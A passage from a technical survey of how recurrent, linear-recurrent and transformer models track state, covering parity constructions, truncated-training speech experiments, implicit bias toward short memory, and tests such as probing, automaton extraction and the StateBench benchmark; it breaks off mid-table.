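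The construction also covers weighted automata, which multiply and add numbers along the string. Merrill and colleagues use exact fractions for these. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that they also give a fixed-precision version for ordinary automata. For every general finite problem, some fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 solves it if a fixed string comes before the input.

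### Parity by rounding

With eigenvalues between 0 and 1, Gated DeltaNet can still solve every star-free problem. Setting the eigenvalue along one key to 0 erases an old value so that a new one can replace it, which makes one layer a flip-flop. The November 2026 paper *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves this and adds a surprise: such a network can also recognise strings of even length, which is parity on a run of 1s. The example uses the key $k = (-3, 4)/5$ and erases the part of the state that lies along it. A state $(p, q)$ therefore becomes

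$$\left(\frac{16p + 12q}{25},\ \frac{12p + 9q}{25}\right),$$

and the eigenvalues of this update are 0 and 1. The computer stores every number as a whole number of 25ths and rounds each product before adding. In units of 1/25, the state (9, 8) changes as follows:

- The new first entry is $16 \cdot 9/25 = 5.76$ plus $12 \cdot 8/25 = 3.84$, which round to 6 and 4 and add up to 10.
- The new second entry is $12 \cdot 9/25 = 4.32$ plus $9 \cdot 8/25 = 2.88$, which round to 4 and 3 and add up to 7.

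From (10, 7), the rounded products are 6 and 3 for the first entry and 5 and 3 for the second, so the state returns to (9, 8). It alternates between these two states forever, so the difference between its entries, 1 or 3, gives the parity of the length.

In exact arithmetic, the state would move from (9, 8) to (9.6, 7.2) and stay there. Grazzi and colleagues describe their networks as having finite precision, but in their proof they multiply the matrices exactly and use the limited precision only to conclude that nearly equal states become identical. Their theorem is correct if the multiplication is exact. The November result covers networks that round inside every multiplication, so the two do not conflict.

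The argument for diagonal networks still holds under this kind of rounding, because it depends only on the order of numbers. If two states are different single numbers, one is always larger, and a non-negative update can't swap them. When an update mixes two entries, the states can be pairs such as (9, 8) and (10, 7), where neither is larger in both entries, so the argument no longer rules out a cycle.

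The cycle also depends on when the computer rounds. If it added the exact products and rounded only the sum, (10, 7) would give 9.76 and 7.32, which round back to 10 and 7, and the state would stop changing. The example therefore shows that the theorem about negative eigenvalues depends on the arithmetic, but not that trained networks use rounding this way. Networks with non-negative eigenvalues succeeded on the paper's soluble tasks, although the matching DeltaNet in Grazzi and colleagues' tests failed on parity.

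*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) also gives a construction that tracks parity with non-negative eigenvalues, provided that each bit appears twice in the input. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a product of two such transitions has no negative or complex eigenvalue, so this construction must depend on rounding too. More general linear networks can work without rounding. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives two matrices whose only eigenvalue is 1 but whose product, applied six times, returns every state to its starting value. A network that uses one matrix for a and the other for b can therefore tell in exact arithmetic whether a string of repeated ab's contains an even number of ab's.

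### Transformers

The level a transformer reaches also depends on its precision. With fixed precision throughout, softmax attention solves exactly the write-once problems under one standard model of the arithmetic, and at most the star-free ones under others. If only the attention sums have higher precision, it solves some but not all star-free problems. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers can solve at most the soluble problems, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits. An idealised transformer that spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching positions solves all the soluble problems. A transformer can also write out intermediate steps, but Steifer proves that with constant precision and only attention layers, the number of steps it needs for parity grows at least as a power of the input's length.

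Steifer also gives a task that suits a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers. The model reads $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must output whether the $j$-th bit plus the total number of 1s is odd. A recurrent layer can track the parity in a small fixed state, and two attention layers can find the $j$-th bit, so a hybrid needs no intermediate steps. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least $n - 1$ bits, however many intermediate steps it writes, because it reads $j$ only after the bits.

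## What training finds

A network that can represent a running sum may still learn a fixed-window function, because the training data often fit both. The running sum and the sum of the last 40 inputs agree on every sequence of up to 40 inputs, so a network trained only on such sequences gets the same loss from either function.

Linear networks with a fixed transition matrix make this easy to see. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) writes the output of such a network after $k$ inputs as

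$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} C A^{k-i} B\, x_i,$$

where $A$ updates the state, $B$ feeds in the input and $C$ reads the state out. Training on sequences of up to 40 inputs constrains only the 40 numbers $CB, CAB, \dots, CA^{39}B$. For the running sum, $A = B = C = 1$, and every number in this list is 1 however far it continues. A buffer of 40 entries with a readout that adds them up has the same first 40 numbers, followed by zeros. The starting weights and the training procedure determine what comes after the fortieth number. Researchers call this influence the implicit bias of training.

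### Online and batch decoding

Tang and Glass compared two ways of running the same weights on a recording. In online decoding, one chain of updates runs from the first frame to the last, and the network reads each label off the current state. In batch decoding, the network starts a fresh chain from the zero state for every frame it labels:

$$z_{t-\kappa} = 0, \qquad z_i = s(z_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad \hat{y}_t = o(z_t).$$

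Batch decoding limits the network to functions of a window of $\kappa$ inputs, while online decoding does not determine which kind of function the network computes. With $\kappa = 40$, batch decoding takes 40,000 updates for a recording of 1,000 frames and online decoding takes 1,000, although the chains in batch decoding can run in parallel.

In either mode, the network can read later frames before labelling a frame. With a lookahead of 20, the label for frame $t$ comes from the state after frame $t + 19$. An LSTM trained and run online to label subphonetic states mislabelled 43.45 percent of frames without lookahead and 28.59 percent with a lookahead of 20. The decoding comparisons below all use a lookahead of 20.

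### Why truncated training amounts to batch decoding

In the original version of truncated backpropagation, which Ronald Williams and Jing Peng described in 1990, the state carries through the whole sequence, and only the error signal stops after a fixed number of steps. When speech recognition engineers train on separate pieces of a recording, they also reset the state to zero at the start of each piece.

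Tang and Glass point out that this is ordinary backpropagation through time applied to batch decoding. Each label depends only on frames in its own piece, so the training loss is that of a fixed-window function, and no change to the weights can lower it by using older frames. At test time, engineers run the same network online.

To save computation, engineers use each chain to predict labels for several frames in a row, which Tang and Glass call consecutive prediction. Some also start each piece from the last state of the previous one. This gives the network a long history again, but the error signal still stops at the edge of each piece.

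### The Wall Street Journal experiment

Tang and Glass trained their three-layer LSTMs on about 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. They measured the frame error rate, the percentage of frames the networks labeled incorrectly, on separate recordings. Every batch chain in the table has 40 frames of context.

| Training | Decoding | Subphonetic states | Phonemes | Words |
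|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Online | 28.59 | 10.76 | 31.45 |
| Online | Batch | 36.45 | 14.99 | 44.84 |
| Batch, one label per chain | Batch | 31.30 | 11.50 | 31.65 |
| Batch, one label per chain | Online | 80.29 | 11.24 | 56.96 |
| Batch, 15 labels per chain | Online | 33.03 | 10.72 | 30.93 |

When the online-trained network labeled subphonetic states, limiting its context to 40 frames raised its error from 28.59 to 36.45 percent. The error was 40.12 percent with 35 frames and 46.70 percent with 30. The network's labels therefore depended on frames about 40 steps back.

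But at least 5.15 of the extra 7.86 points do not come from losing the old frames, because the batch-trained network also had only 40 frames and reached 31.30 percent. Those points probably come from the restart. A network trained on whole recordings starts from the zero state only at the beginning of a recording, and batch decoding makes it start from that state in the middle of a word. On words, the batch-trained network was within 0.2 points of the online-trained one, although 40 frames is only about 0.4 seconds of speech. Tang and Glass conclude that much of the long-term dependency in the data is probably Markov.

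The batch-trained network labelled subphonetic states about as well as the online-trained one when each chain restarted, but it got 80.29% of frames wrong when a single chain ran through the recording. Tang and Glass take this as strong evidence that the network does not behave like a recursive function.

### States that never occurred in training

The training setup could also explain that result. With one label per chain, training always applied the readout the same number of steps after the zero state. Online decoding applies it after 100 or 1,000 steps, and training did not determine the readout's output for the states that arise there.

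Suppose a network has to report the average loudness of the last 40 frames. It can add up the loudness in one cell and divide by 40 at the readout. This is exactly right if the chain restarts for every frame and runs over only the last 40, because the restarts alone limit the sum to that window. Without restarts, the cell holds the total since the start of the recording, and after 1,000 frames of loudness 1 the output is 25 instead of 1. A high online error can therefore mean that a network retains too much past input.

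The figures for subphonetic states fit this reading. The batch-trained network labelled 68.70 percent of frames correctly in batch and 19.71 percent online, so at least 49 percent of frames went from right to wrong. Apart from padding at the start of a recording, the two runs differ only in what the state carries over from before the 40-frame window, so frames older than the window changed the label about half the time. If the update had been a contraction that forgot everything within 40 steps, the labels would have been nearly the same in both modes. The LSTM's online labels therefore depended on more than the last 40 frames, and the older frames made them less accurate.

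This reading also explains why consecutive prediction helps. With 15 labels per chain, the network has to be right at 15 different distances from the zero state, so a readout that works at only one distance fails in training. Five labels per chain made no difference to the online error (80.21 percent), but ten reduced it to 46.82 percent and fifteen to 33.03 percent. Tang and Glass say that consecutive prediction moves the LSTMs towards recursive functions. But the subphonetic figures don't show that the networks make good use of a long history. An update could give the right label at any distance from the start by discarding old frames, and the network with 15 labels per chain had a slightly lower error in batch (32.27 percent) than online (33.03 percent).

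### Phonemes, words and gradients

The phoneme network trained in batch with 40 frames made slightly fewer errors online than in batch. With 30 frames, its error rose from 12.89 percent in batch to 21.97 percent online. Tang and Glass suspect that phonemes are more local than subphonetic states, but that can't be the whole explanation. They expected words to need the longest context, yet the word network deteriorated much less than the subphonetic one. If training leaves the readout undetermined for unfamiliar states, some networks may do better online by chance.

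With 15 labels per chain, the phoneme and word networks did as well online as networks trained online. The word network also did better online (30.93 percent) than in batch (32.34), so it may have learned to use frames from before the window. Tang and Glass give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so a gap of a point or so may be due to chance.

Tang and Glass also applied their gradient test to the best online-trained and batch-trained networks for subphonetic states, measuring how much a small change in frame $t - 20$ affects the label at frame $t$. The batch-trained network's gradients were concentrated near zero, and the online-trained network's were more spread out. They regard this as confirmation that the batch-trained network behaves like a Markov function.

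The measurement is weaker evidence than that. With a lookahead of 20, frame $t - 20$ comes 39 steps before the readout. That is within 40 frames of context, so an order-40 function need not have a small gradient with respect to that frame. A network can also have tiny gradients and a lasting memory, as the latch does.

Tang and Glass write that it is difficult to conclude from their experiments whether the LSTMs learned Markov or recursive functions. The data may mix short and long dependencies, or the LSTMs may learn to forget. Their time-delay network, which computes a fixed-window function by design, reached 34.19 percent on subphonetic states and 32.24 percent on words, but they say they would need more work to conclude anything from that comparison. But the experiment does show that the same architecture, with the same number of weights, can compute very different functions depending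 on how the training sequences are cut.

### Gradient descent and short memory

*Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues, 2021) showed that gradient descent favours short memory even when the sequences are not cut and the error signal runs through their whole length. The paper studied linear networks with a fixed transition matrix and random starting weights, in the limit of infinitely many units.

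Such a network computes a weighted sum of past inputs, and so does a convolution whose window covers the whole sequence. Given enough units, the two can represent the same functions on sequences of a fixed length, but they learn at different speeds. Emami and colleagues proved that training the recurrent network is the same as training a convolution in which the weight on the input $j$ steps back learns at a rate proportional to a factor $\rho_j$. If the starting weights for the input and the readout have variance 1, and those of the transition matrix have variance $\nu$, then

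$$\rho_j = j\,\nu^{j-1} + 2\nu^j.$$

The network is stable at the start only if $\nu$ is below 1, so the factor $\rho_j$ eventually shrinks geometrically as $j$ grows. With $\nu = 0.3$, the value used in the experiments, $\rho_0$ is 2 and $\rho_{10}$ is about 0.0002. The weight on an input ten steps back is therefore learned about 10,000 times more slowly than the weight on the current input. The number of gradient descent steps needed to learn a delay of $j$ grows exponentially with $j$.

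Emami and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 units to repeat their input after a delay, on sequences of 20 steps. The recurrent network's error rose with the delay, while an ordinary convolution's error hardly changed.

The bias can be useful when data are scarce. In another experiment, the models predicted a macaque's reaching movements from the activity of 52 neurons. Trained on 4.5 minutes of recording, the recurrent network explained 43 percent of the variance in one direction of movement and the convolution 39 percent. With all 51 minutes, the recurrent network explained 59 percent and the convolution 60 percent.

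Emami and colleagues analyse a limit in which training barely moves each weight from its starting value. Their theory doesn't cover networks whose weights change a lot or networks with a nonlinear update, and training can produce quite different results in those cases.

### Parity from strings of ten symbols

Streaming parity is a clean test of what training finds, because a fixed window can fit any finite training set but can't compute parity for strings of arbitrary length. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a plain recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to compute the parity of every binary string of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings in all. Computing the parity of only the last ten symbols would fit all of these strings, but the trained network was also correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

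To see how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network after each pass through the data. They treated every hidden vector as a state and merged vectors that were almost identical. The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the data. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite and determined the output for strings of any length. The error on long strings fell at the same moment for all lengths. The final automaton had many more than two states, but merging the redundant ones left the two-state machine for parity.

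Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two histories have nearby states and need the same outputs from now on, and the network is right after one and wrong after the other. Moving the second state towards the first moves its output towards the right answer too, so gradient descent tends to pull them together. In a simplified model of two such states, they merge if they agree on every continuation in the training data and

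$$N \cdot G^{\,n-m} > C.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training continuations the two histories share, $m$ is the length of the shorter history, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture. $G$ is the average factor by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training, and is below 1 when the starting weights are small. With $G = 1/2$, each extra symbol in the shorter history doubles the left side, so long histories merge before short ones. In the trained network, 103,460 pairs of states had merged, and the two states in every pair had the same future outputs.

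This is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence, restricted to the continuations in the training data. It also suggests why the network did not learn the parity of the last ten symbols, which needs 1,024 states. On strings of at most ten symbols, histories with the same parity have the same correct outputs for every continuation, so nothing in training requires the network to give them different states.

The formula predicts that generalisation needs enough data and small enough starting weights, and the experiments matched this prediction. Every network fitted its training strings perfectly. On strings of length 100, accuracy jumped from chance to 100 percent once both conditions were met. Small starting weights put a network close to a fixed-window function, and in the analysis by Emami and colleagues they keep its memory short, but here they helped the network learn a state that lasts forever.

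van Rossem and Saxe found the same pattern with tanh units and on random tasks with up to seven states. Their model ignores noise and any interaction among more than two states, and they say themselves that networks do not learn such algorithms consistently.

### Tests on formal languages

Larger tests also train on short strings and test on long ones. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. Each network answered only after the input ended, with no feedback along the way. The plain recurrent network and the LSTM scored 100 percent on all four tasks that a finite automaton can solve. A transformer scored 52 percent on parity, where guessing scores 50.

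These scores are the best of ten random starts, so they measure whether training can find the rule, not how often it does. Delétang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall slightly with length on some tasks they counted as solved. They attribute this to small inaccuracies in the state updates, which build up over a long string. Since they tested only up to a maximum length, they don't claim that any network generalises to every length.

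Butoi and colleagues trained networks to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, using strings of up to 500 symbols. A single yes/no answer per string gives a network little to learn from, and how much it helps depends on which strings must be rejected. A random string is often so unlike the accepted ones that a network can reject it without learning the rule, so they produced half of the candidate strings for rejection by making a few random edits to accepted strings. Training the network to predict the next symbol as well sometimes helped, but no combination of objectives was best for every language and architecture. The plain recurrent network and the LSTM often beat the transformer. Outside the regular languages, none of the three generalised perfectly except on one language, which requires counting to find which symbol is in the majority.

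In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained models on strings of length 1 to 40, with a single label at the end of each string, and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. They report the percentage of correct answers averaged over three random starts, which is a better guide to what training usually finds.

| Task | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet |
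|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.4 |
| Position on a circle of five | 100.0 | 60.3 | 25.8 |
| First symbol of a binary string | 82.2 | 100.0 | 52.4 |
| Matching brackets, at most 12 deep | 92.7 | 82.1 | 74.6 |

The LSTM scored 60.3 on the circle task, while Delétang and colleagues reported a score of 100 from their best LSTM run. An LSTM can learn the rule, but it mostly did not in three runs with these settings.

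The plain network extended parity perfectly to 500 symbols but often failed to retain the first symbol, although both functions need one bit of state. Parity depends just as much on the first symbol, so the difference isn't explained by Pert and colleagues' point that early symbols are harder to remember because they go through more updates than late ones.

Gated DeltaNet's failure on parity is expected if its eigenvalues stay between 0 and 1. Its failure on the first symbol probably has more to do with training, since two such layers can represent that function.

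Pert and colleagues also built a network that combines neighbouring symbols into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so a string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds. They designed the combining step to make the grouping matter little to the result, as with addition. The network scored 100 percent on 18 of their 21 tasks. The other three were bracket languages with deep nesting, where accuracy rose to at least 99.9 percent with longer training strings. Pert and colleagues attribute the earlier errors to short training strings that contained too few of the possible bracket combinations.

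### State tracking from code

A language model usually learns only to predict the next token, without labels for the state it should track. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, therefore turned the shuffling of five objects into Python sessions. Each command rearranges the values of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current order. They never reveal the whole order because that would let the model ignore everything earlier, and a window reaching back to the latest print statement would be enough.

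Siems and colleagues trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, one with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and the other with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Each model had about 280 million parameters. All three trained on the same sessions in four stages, from 8 commands with a print after every command to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. On test sessions of 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth, only DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 tracked the variables reliably, and it did so from all five random starts.

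The successful model used the wider range of eigenvalues. One of its 144 heads, in layer 12, almost always applied a full reflection, which has an eigenvalue of −1. When the researchers gradually squeezed that head's eigenvalues into the range from 0 to 1, the model's predictions got much worse. Doing the same to any other head in the layer had no effect.

How often prints reveal the state also matters. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, the model's accuracy fell quickly as prints became rarer. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

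Real programs are harder to track than these sessions because a model often can't see what a command did. Suppose a program is in state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. At each step, a command moves it to state 1 with probability 1/2, and a print then shows that it didn't move. An ideal observer again gives states 2 and 3 probability 1/2 each. A linear update that stores the probabilities can set state 1 to zero, but it can't scale the other two back up, because the right factor depends on the stored probabilities themselves. Those two entries fall from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and after 30 rounds both are below one billionth. A nonlinear network can rescale at every step. Siems and colleagues show this problem for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but they do not prove that every linear network must fail.

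## How to tell whether a network uses a window or a state

Networks with the same training loss can compute different functions, so a tester needs inputs for which a window and a state would produce different outputs. Tang and Glass restarted their network before every label, but restarts can put a network into states that never occurred in training. Other tests change what the network reads or examine its hidden vectors.

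### Two histories with the same ending

The most direct test uses two histories that end in the same $\kappa$ inputs but require different outputs. If the network gives the right output after both, its output depends on more than the last $\kappa$ inputs, which rules out a window of length $\kappa$ or shorter. A longer window could still be enough, so the tester has to repeat the test with longer shared endings.

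Equal outputs are weaker evidence, because the network may have lost the difference between these two histories but kept others. If the outputs differ but are wrong, old inputs affect the output without improving it, as in the speech LSTMs that did badly without restarts.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into scores that compare a trained model with the finite automaton that generated its data. For two histories that lead to different states, they find continuations that are possible after only one of them and check whether the model makes the same distinction. For two histories that lead to the same state, they check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

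In their main experiment, each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The taxi's position depends on the origin and every turn since, much like a running total. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route and scored them from 0 to 1:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear readout finds the intersection | Tells different states apart (recall) | Treats equal states alike |
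|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All the trained models almost always predict a legal turn, but only the one trained on random walks reliably distinguishes different states. The others' failure to do this reliably matters when a driver has to leave the planned route. When 1 percent of turns were replaced at random, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time with half the turns replaced.

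These transformers can attend to the whole route, so their low scores are not evidence that they use a window. A test for a window must also compare histories with the same ending, such as two taxi routes that start in different places but have the same last forty turns. Computing the scores requires a known automaton, which nobody has for English.

### Loss with part of the history removed

For ordinary text, a tester can measure how much worse a model predicts when it reads only the last $n$ tokens. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) did this with LSTM language models. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its full-history value with 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. The number of tokens needed depended on the word being predicted. It was only ten for determiners such as "the", about 50 for words that occurred at least 800 times in training,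 and more than 200 for rarer words.

Khandelwal and colleagues also altered the distant context instead of removing it. Shuffling or reversing the tokens more than 50 positions back did not affect the loss, but replacing them with random text from the training set did. The LSTM was therefore using the identity of distant words but not their order. A slowly fading sum of word vectors, which needs only a small state, would behave the same way.

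The loss curve gives the window length needed to stay within a tolerated error, but it doesn't show that the network has a fixed window. With a gap of 1 percent, there may still be some words that the network can predict only by using information from before the window. The curve can also overstate how much history matters, because the LSTMs were trained on uninterrupted text and were given shortened histories only in the test. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore call their measured losses upper bounds.

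They also varied the number of steps in truncated backpropagation, the model size and the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off). These changes affected perplexity but not the shape of the curve, which is some evidence against Miller's suggestion that language models have short memories because of truncated training.

### Strings longer than any in training

Suppose three models have to give the parity of a binary string, and every training string has at most ten symbols.

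- The window model outputs the parity of the last ten symbols.
- The one-bit model stores the parity and flips it at each 1.
- The rotating model stores an arrow that starts out pointing right. Each 1 should turn it by 180 degrees, but training has left the weights slightly off, and it turns by 179. The readout is "even" if the arrow points to the right and "odd" if it points to the left.

After $n$ 1s, the arrow is $n$ degrees away from where it should be. The rotating model is therefore right below 90 ones, wrong from 91 to 269, and right again from 271 to 449. On random strings, the models score as follows:

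| String length | Window model | One-bit model | Rotating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 720 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At length 11 the window model misses the first symbol, which is a 1 half the time, so it scores 50 percent. At every greater length, the symbols outside the window contain an odd number of 1s half the time, so the score stays at 50 percent. Any model whose window is shorter than the string also scores 50 percent, whatever function it computes. A score clearly above or below 50 percent therefore rules out such a window, so the rotating model's 0 percent at length 300 proves that it has a long memory.

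The window model outputs "even" both for a 1 followed by ten 0s and for a string of eleven 0s. The other two models output "odd" for the first string and "even" for the second, so these two strings are enough to separate the window model from the others.

The test strings need to be chosen carefully, because natural data may contain few decisive symbols. If each symbol is a 1 with probability 1/100, the window model still scores 99 percent at length 11, 91 percent at length 20, and 58 percent at length 100.

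### Changing an old input

A tester should replace an old input with a different possible value, keep the later inputs the same and compare the outputs. If a change 50 steps back alters the output, the output depends on more than the last 50 inputs. Checking gradients instead can miss this dependence, because a network such as the tanh latch can retain an input while the gradient with respect to that input vanishes.

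A tester can also count the positions at which a change alters the output. A function of the last $\kappa$ inputs has at most $\kappa$ such positions, while the parity of $n$ symbols has $n$. But a low count does not prove that the network uses a window. If the network stores whether an a has occurred, changing an a affects what it stores only when the string has no other a, so the tester needs some idea of what the network might be storing.

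Activation patching makes similar changes inside a network. Researchers run the model on an altered input, restore the activations from the original run at one place, and check whether the original answer returns. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) applies this to models that track shuffled objects. Such a model might compute the shuffle's parity (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps), which needs a fixed number of layers, and work out the rest of the order separately. If the altered input has the same parity as the original, the part of the hidden vectors that stores parity does not change. Comparing altered inputs that match the original's parity with ones that don't therefore helps distinguish this method from tracking each swap.

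### What an untrained network already does

Hidden vectors can form clusters before any training. With small random weights, each update is a contraction, so histories that share a long suffix lead to nearby hidden vectors. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that these clusters correspond to the contexts of a Markov model and are useful for prediction.

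To measure how useful a recurrent network's hidden vectors are for prediction, Tiňo and colleagues built neural prediction machines. They ran the network over the training sequence with its weights fixed, divided the resulting hidden vectors into up to 300 regions with a standard clustering method, and counted which symbols followed the vectors in each region. To predict, the machine updates its hidden vector as the network does, but replaces the network's readout with the counts for the region that contains the current vector.

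When the network is untrained, the machine built by clustering its hidden vectors behaves like a variable-order Markov model. The clustering puts more regions where hidden vectors are dense, and they are dense where many histories share a long suffix, so those histories get longer contexts. The clustering sets these lengths without using the next symbol, which a variable-order model would use.

Tiňo and colleagues compared the models on two sequences, each with an alphabet of four symbols. One came from a chaotic laser. They classified 10,000 changes between successive measurements as large or small rises or falls, then trained the models on 8,000 of them and tested on the other 2,000.

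The other came from an artificial language. The first half of each string contains 1s and 2s, and the second half matches them in reverse order, with a 3 for each 1 and a 4 for each 2, as in 1243. Training and testing each used 1,000 strings in a row, or about 6,200 symbols.

The networks were Elman networks with 16 units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives the average loss with base-4 logarithms, so a model that assigns all four symbols equal probability scores 1. The network results are averages over ten runs.

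| Model | Laser | Mirrored language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov model, at best | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Untrained network with counts | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Trained network with counts | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Best possible | not known | 0.477 |

On the laser series, the untrained network with counts already beat the variable-order model and achieved 0.83 of the trained network's 0.86 improvement over equal guessing. Someone who saw only the trained network's score and tidy clusters could easily credit training with nearly all of that improvement. On the mirrored language, the untrained network did worse than the variable-order model, and training closed about 70 percent of the gap between that model and the best possible score.

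Tiňo and colleagues conclude that, to find out what training has added to a recurrent network, researchers should compare the trained network with two null models: a variable-order Markov model and a prediction machine built from the same network before training. Beating both shows that training found something beyond the initial bias, but does not prove that the network uses an unlimited state. The strings of the mirrored language had at most 20 symbols, so a window of 20 contains everything a predictor needs. The Markov models fell short because they had at most 300 contexts and little data.

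### Extracting an automaton

Researchers have tried to extract finite automata from trained networks since the early 1990s. In the original method, they run the network on many strings, group the hidden vectors into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. An arrow labeled with a symbol goes from one cluster to another if reading that symbol moves the hidden vector from the first to the second.

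*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that this worked very well for networks trained on small artificial languages. It also cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its states to match the language's automaton. Robust learning therefore requires clusters, but the untrained networks show that finding clusters is not enough to establish that a network has learned robustly.

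John Kolen raised that objection in the 1990s, along with two others that Tiňo and colleagues recount. Hidden vectors in the same cluster can lead to different clusters after the same symbol, so the extracted machine may not have a definite next state. Trivial changes in how an observer records the states can also produce extracted machines with very different computational power.

Newer methods depend less on clusters. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe how Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted a learning algorithm called L*. The algorithm tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds the smallest automaton that fits the results, and then searches for a string that the two classify differently. Each such string leads to a larger automaton. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from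 Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite alphabets, such as the real numbers.

The permutation test for definite languages determines exactly whether an extracted automaton uses a window or a lasting state. By that test, the parity machine that van Rossem and Saxe extracted has a lasting state, because reading a 1 swaps its two states.

But the answer applies to the network only if the automaton matches it. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that for language models built on ReLU networks with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent. An algorithm can compare them on strings up to a given length, but this can take exponential time.

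A network with finite precision has finitely many states, so whether it is equivalent to a given automaton is decidable in principle. Two automata with $N$ and $M$ states are equivalent if they agree on every string of up to $N + M - 2$ symbols. However, the LSTM of Tang and Glass has too many possible states for this check to be feasible. In practice, researchers compare the automaton and the network on a sample of strings.

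### Probing for a tracked state

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, trained to predict some quantity from a network's hidden vectors. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used probes on transformers and several kinds of recurrent network trained to predict the next symbol. One of the sources that generated the symbols has three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates all three after every symbol. The probe is a single linear map, plus a constant, fitted to predict these probabilities from the hidden vectors.

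Riechers and colleagues included the kind of null models that Tiňo and colleagues asked for. Probes on untrained networks fitted poorly. Riechers and colleagues also probed for the contexts of an order-3 Markov approximation. They compared the fits by checking how closely similarities between pairs of histories in the probe's output matched the true similarities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ideal predictor's state scored 0.99 to 1.00 for all three sources tested, and the order-3 approximation scored 0.36 to 0.88.

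The result rules out an order-3 model but not a longer window. In the source with three hidden states, every state can follow every other, so old symbols soon lose their influence and a moderately long window gives almost the same probabilities as the full history. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on the same source with sequences of only ten symbols. Over 10 million training steps, the probe's error and the excess loss fell together. In one run ten times as long, the probe's error eventually rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the correlation between the two declines doesn't show that the better representation caused the better predictions.

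A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probes identified the taxi's intersection more than 90 percent of the time in models that mostly failed to distinguish states. A powerful probe may also do the computation itself. For example, a nonlinear probe could calculate the parity of the last ten symbols from a buffer that stores them, even if the network never did.

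### StateBench

The November 2026 paper *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests the four levels of the hierarchy described earlier. Each problem lists starting values for 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, followed by 8 to 64,000 assignments, and the model must give the final values. The assignments leave a variable unchanged at the easiest level, overwrite it at the second, add to it with wraparound at the third, and swap two variables at the hardest.

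The hardest problem is generated first and the other three are derived from it, so all levels have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions. Each problem is written in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and stories about people moving between rooms. Most of the tests are multiple choice with five options, so guessing scores 20 percent.

They trained six kinds of model with 275 million parameters on problems of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000:

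| Model | Three easier levels | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encodings | learns the two easiest, fails just beyond the training length | does not fully learn even the training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary encodings | on the two easiest, holds to about 10 times the training length | does not fully learn even the training lengths |
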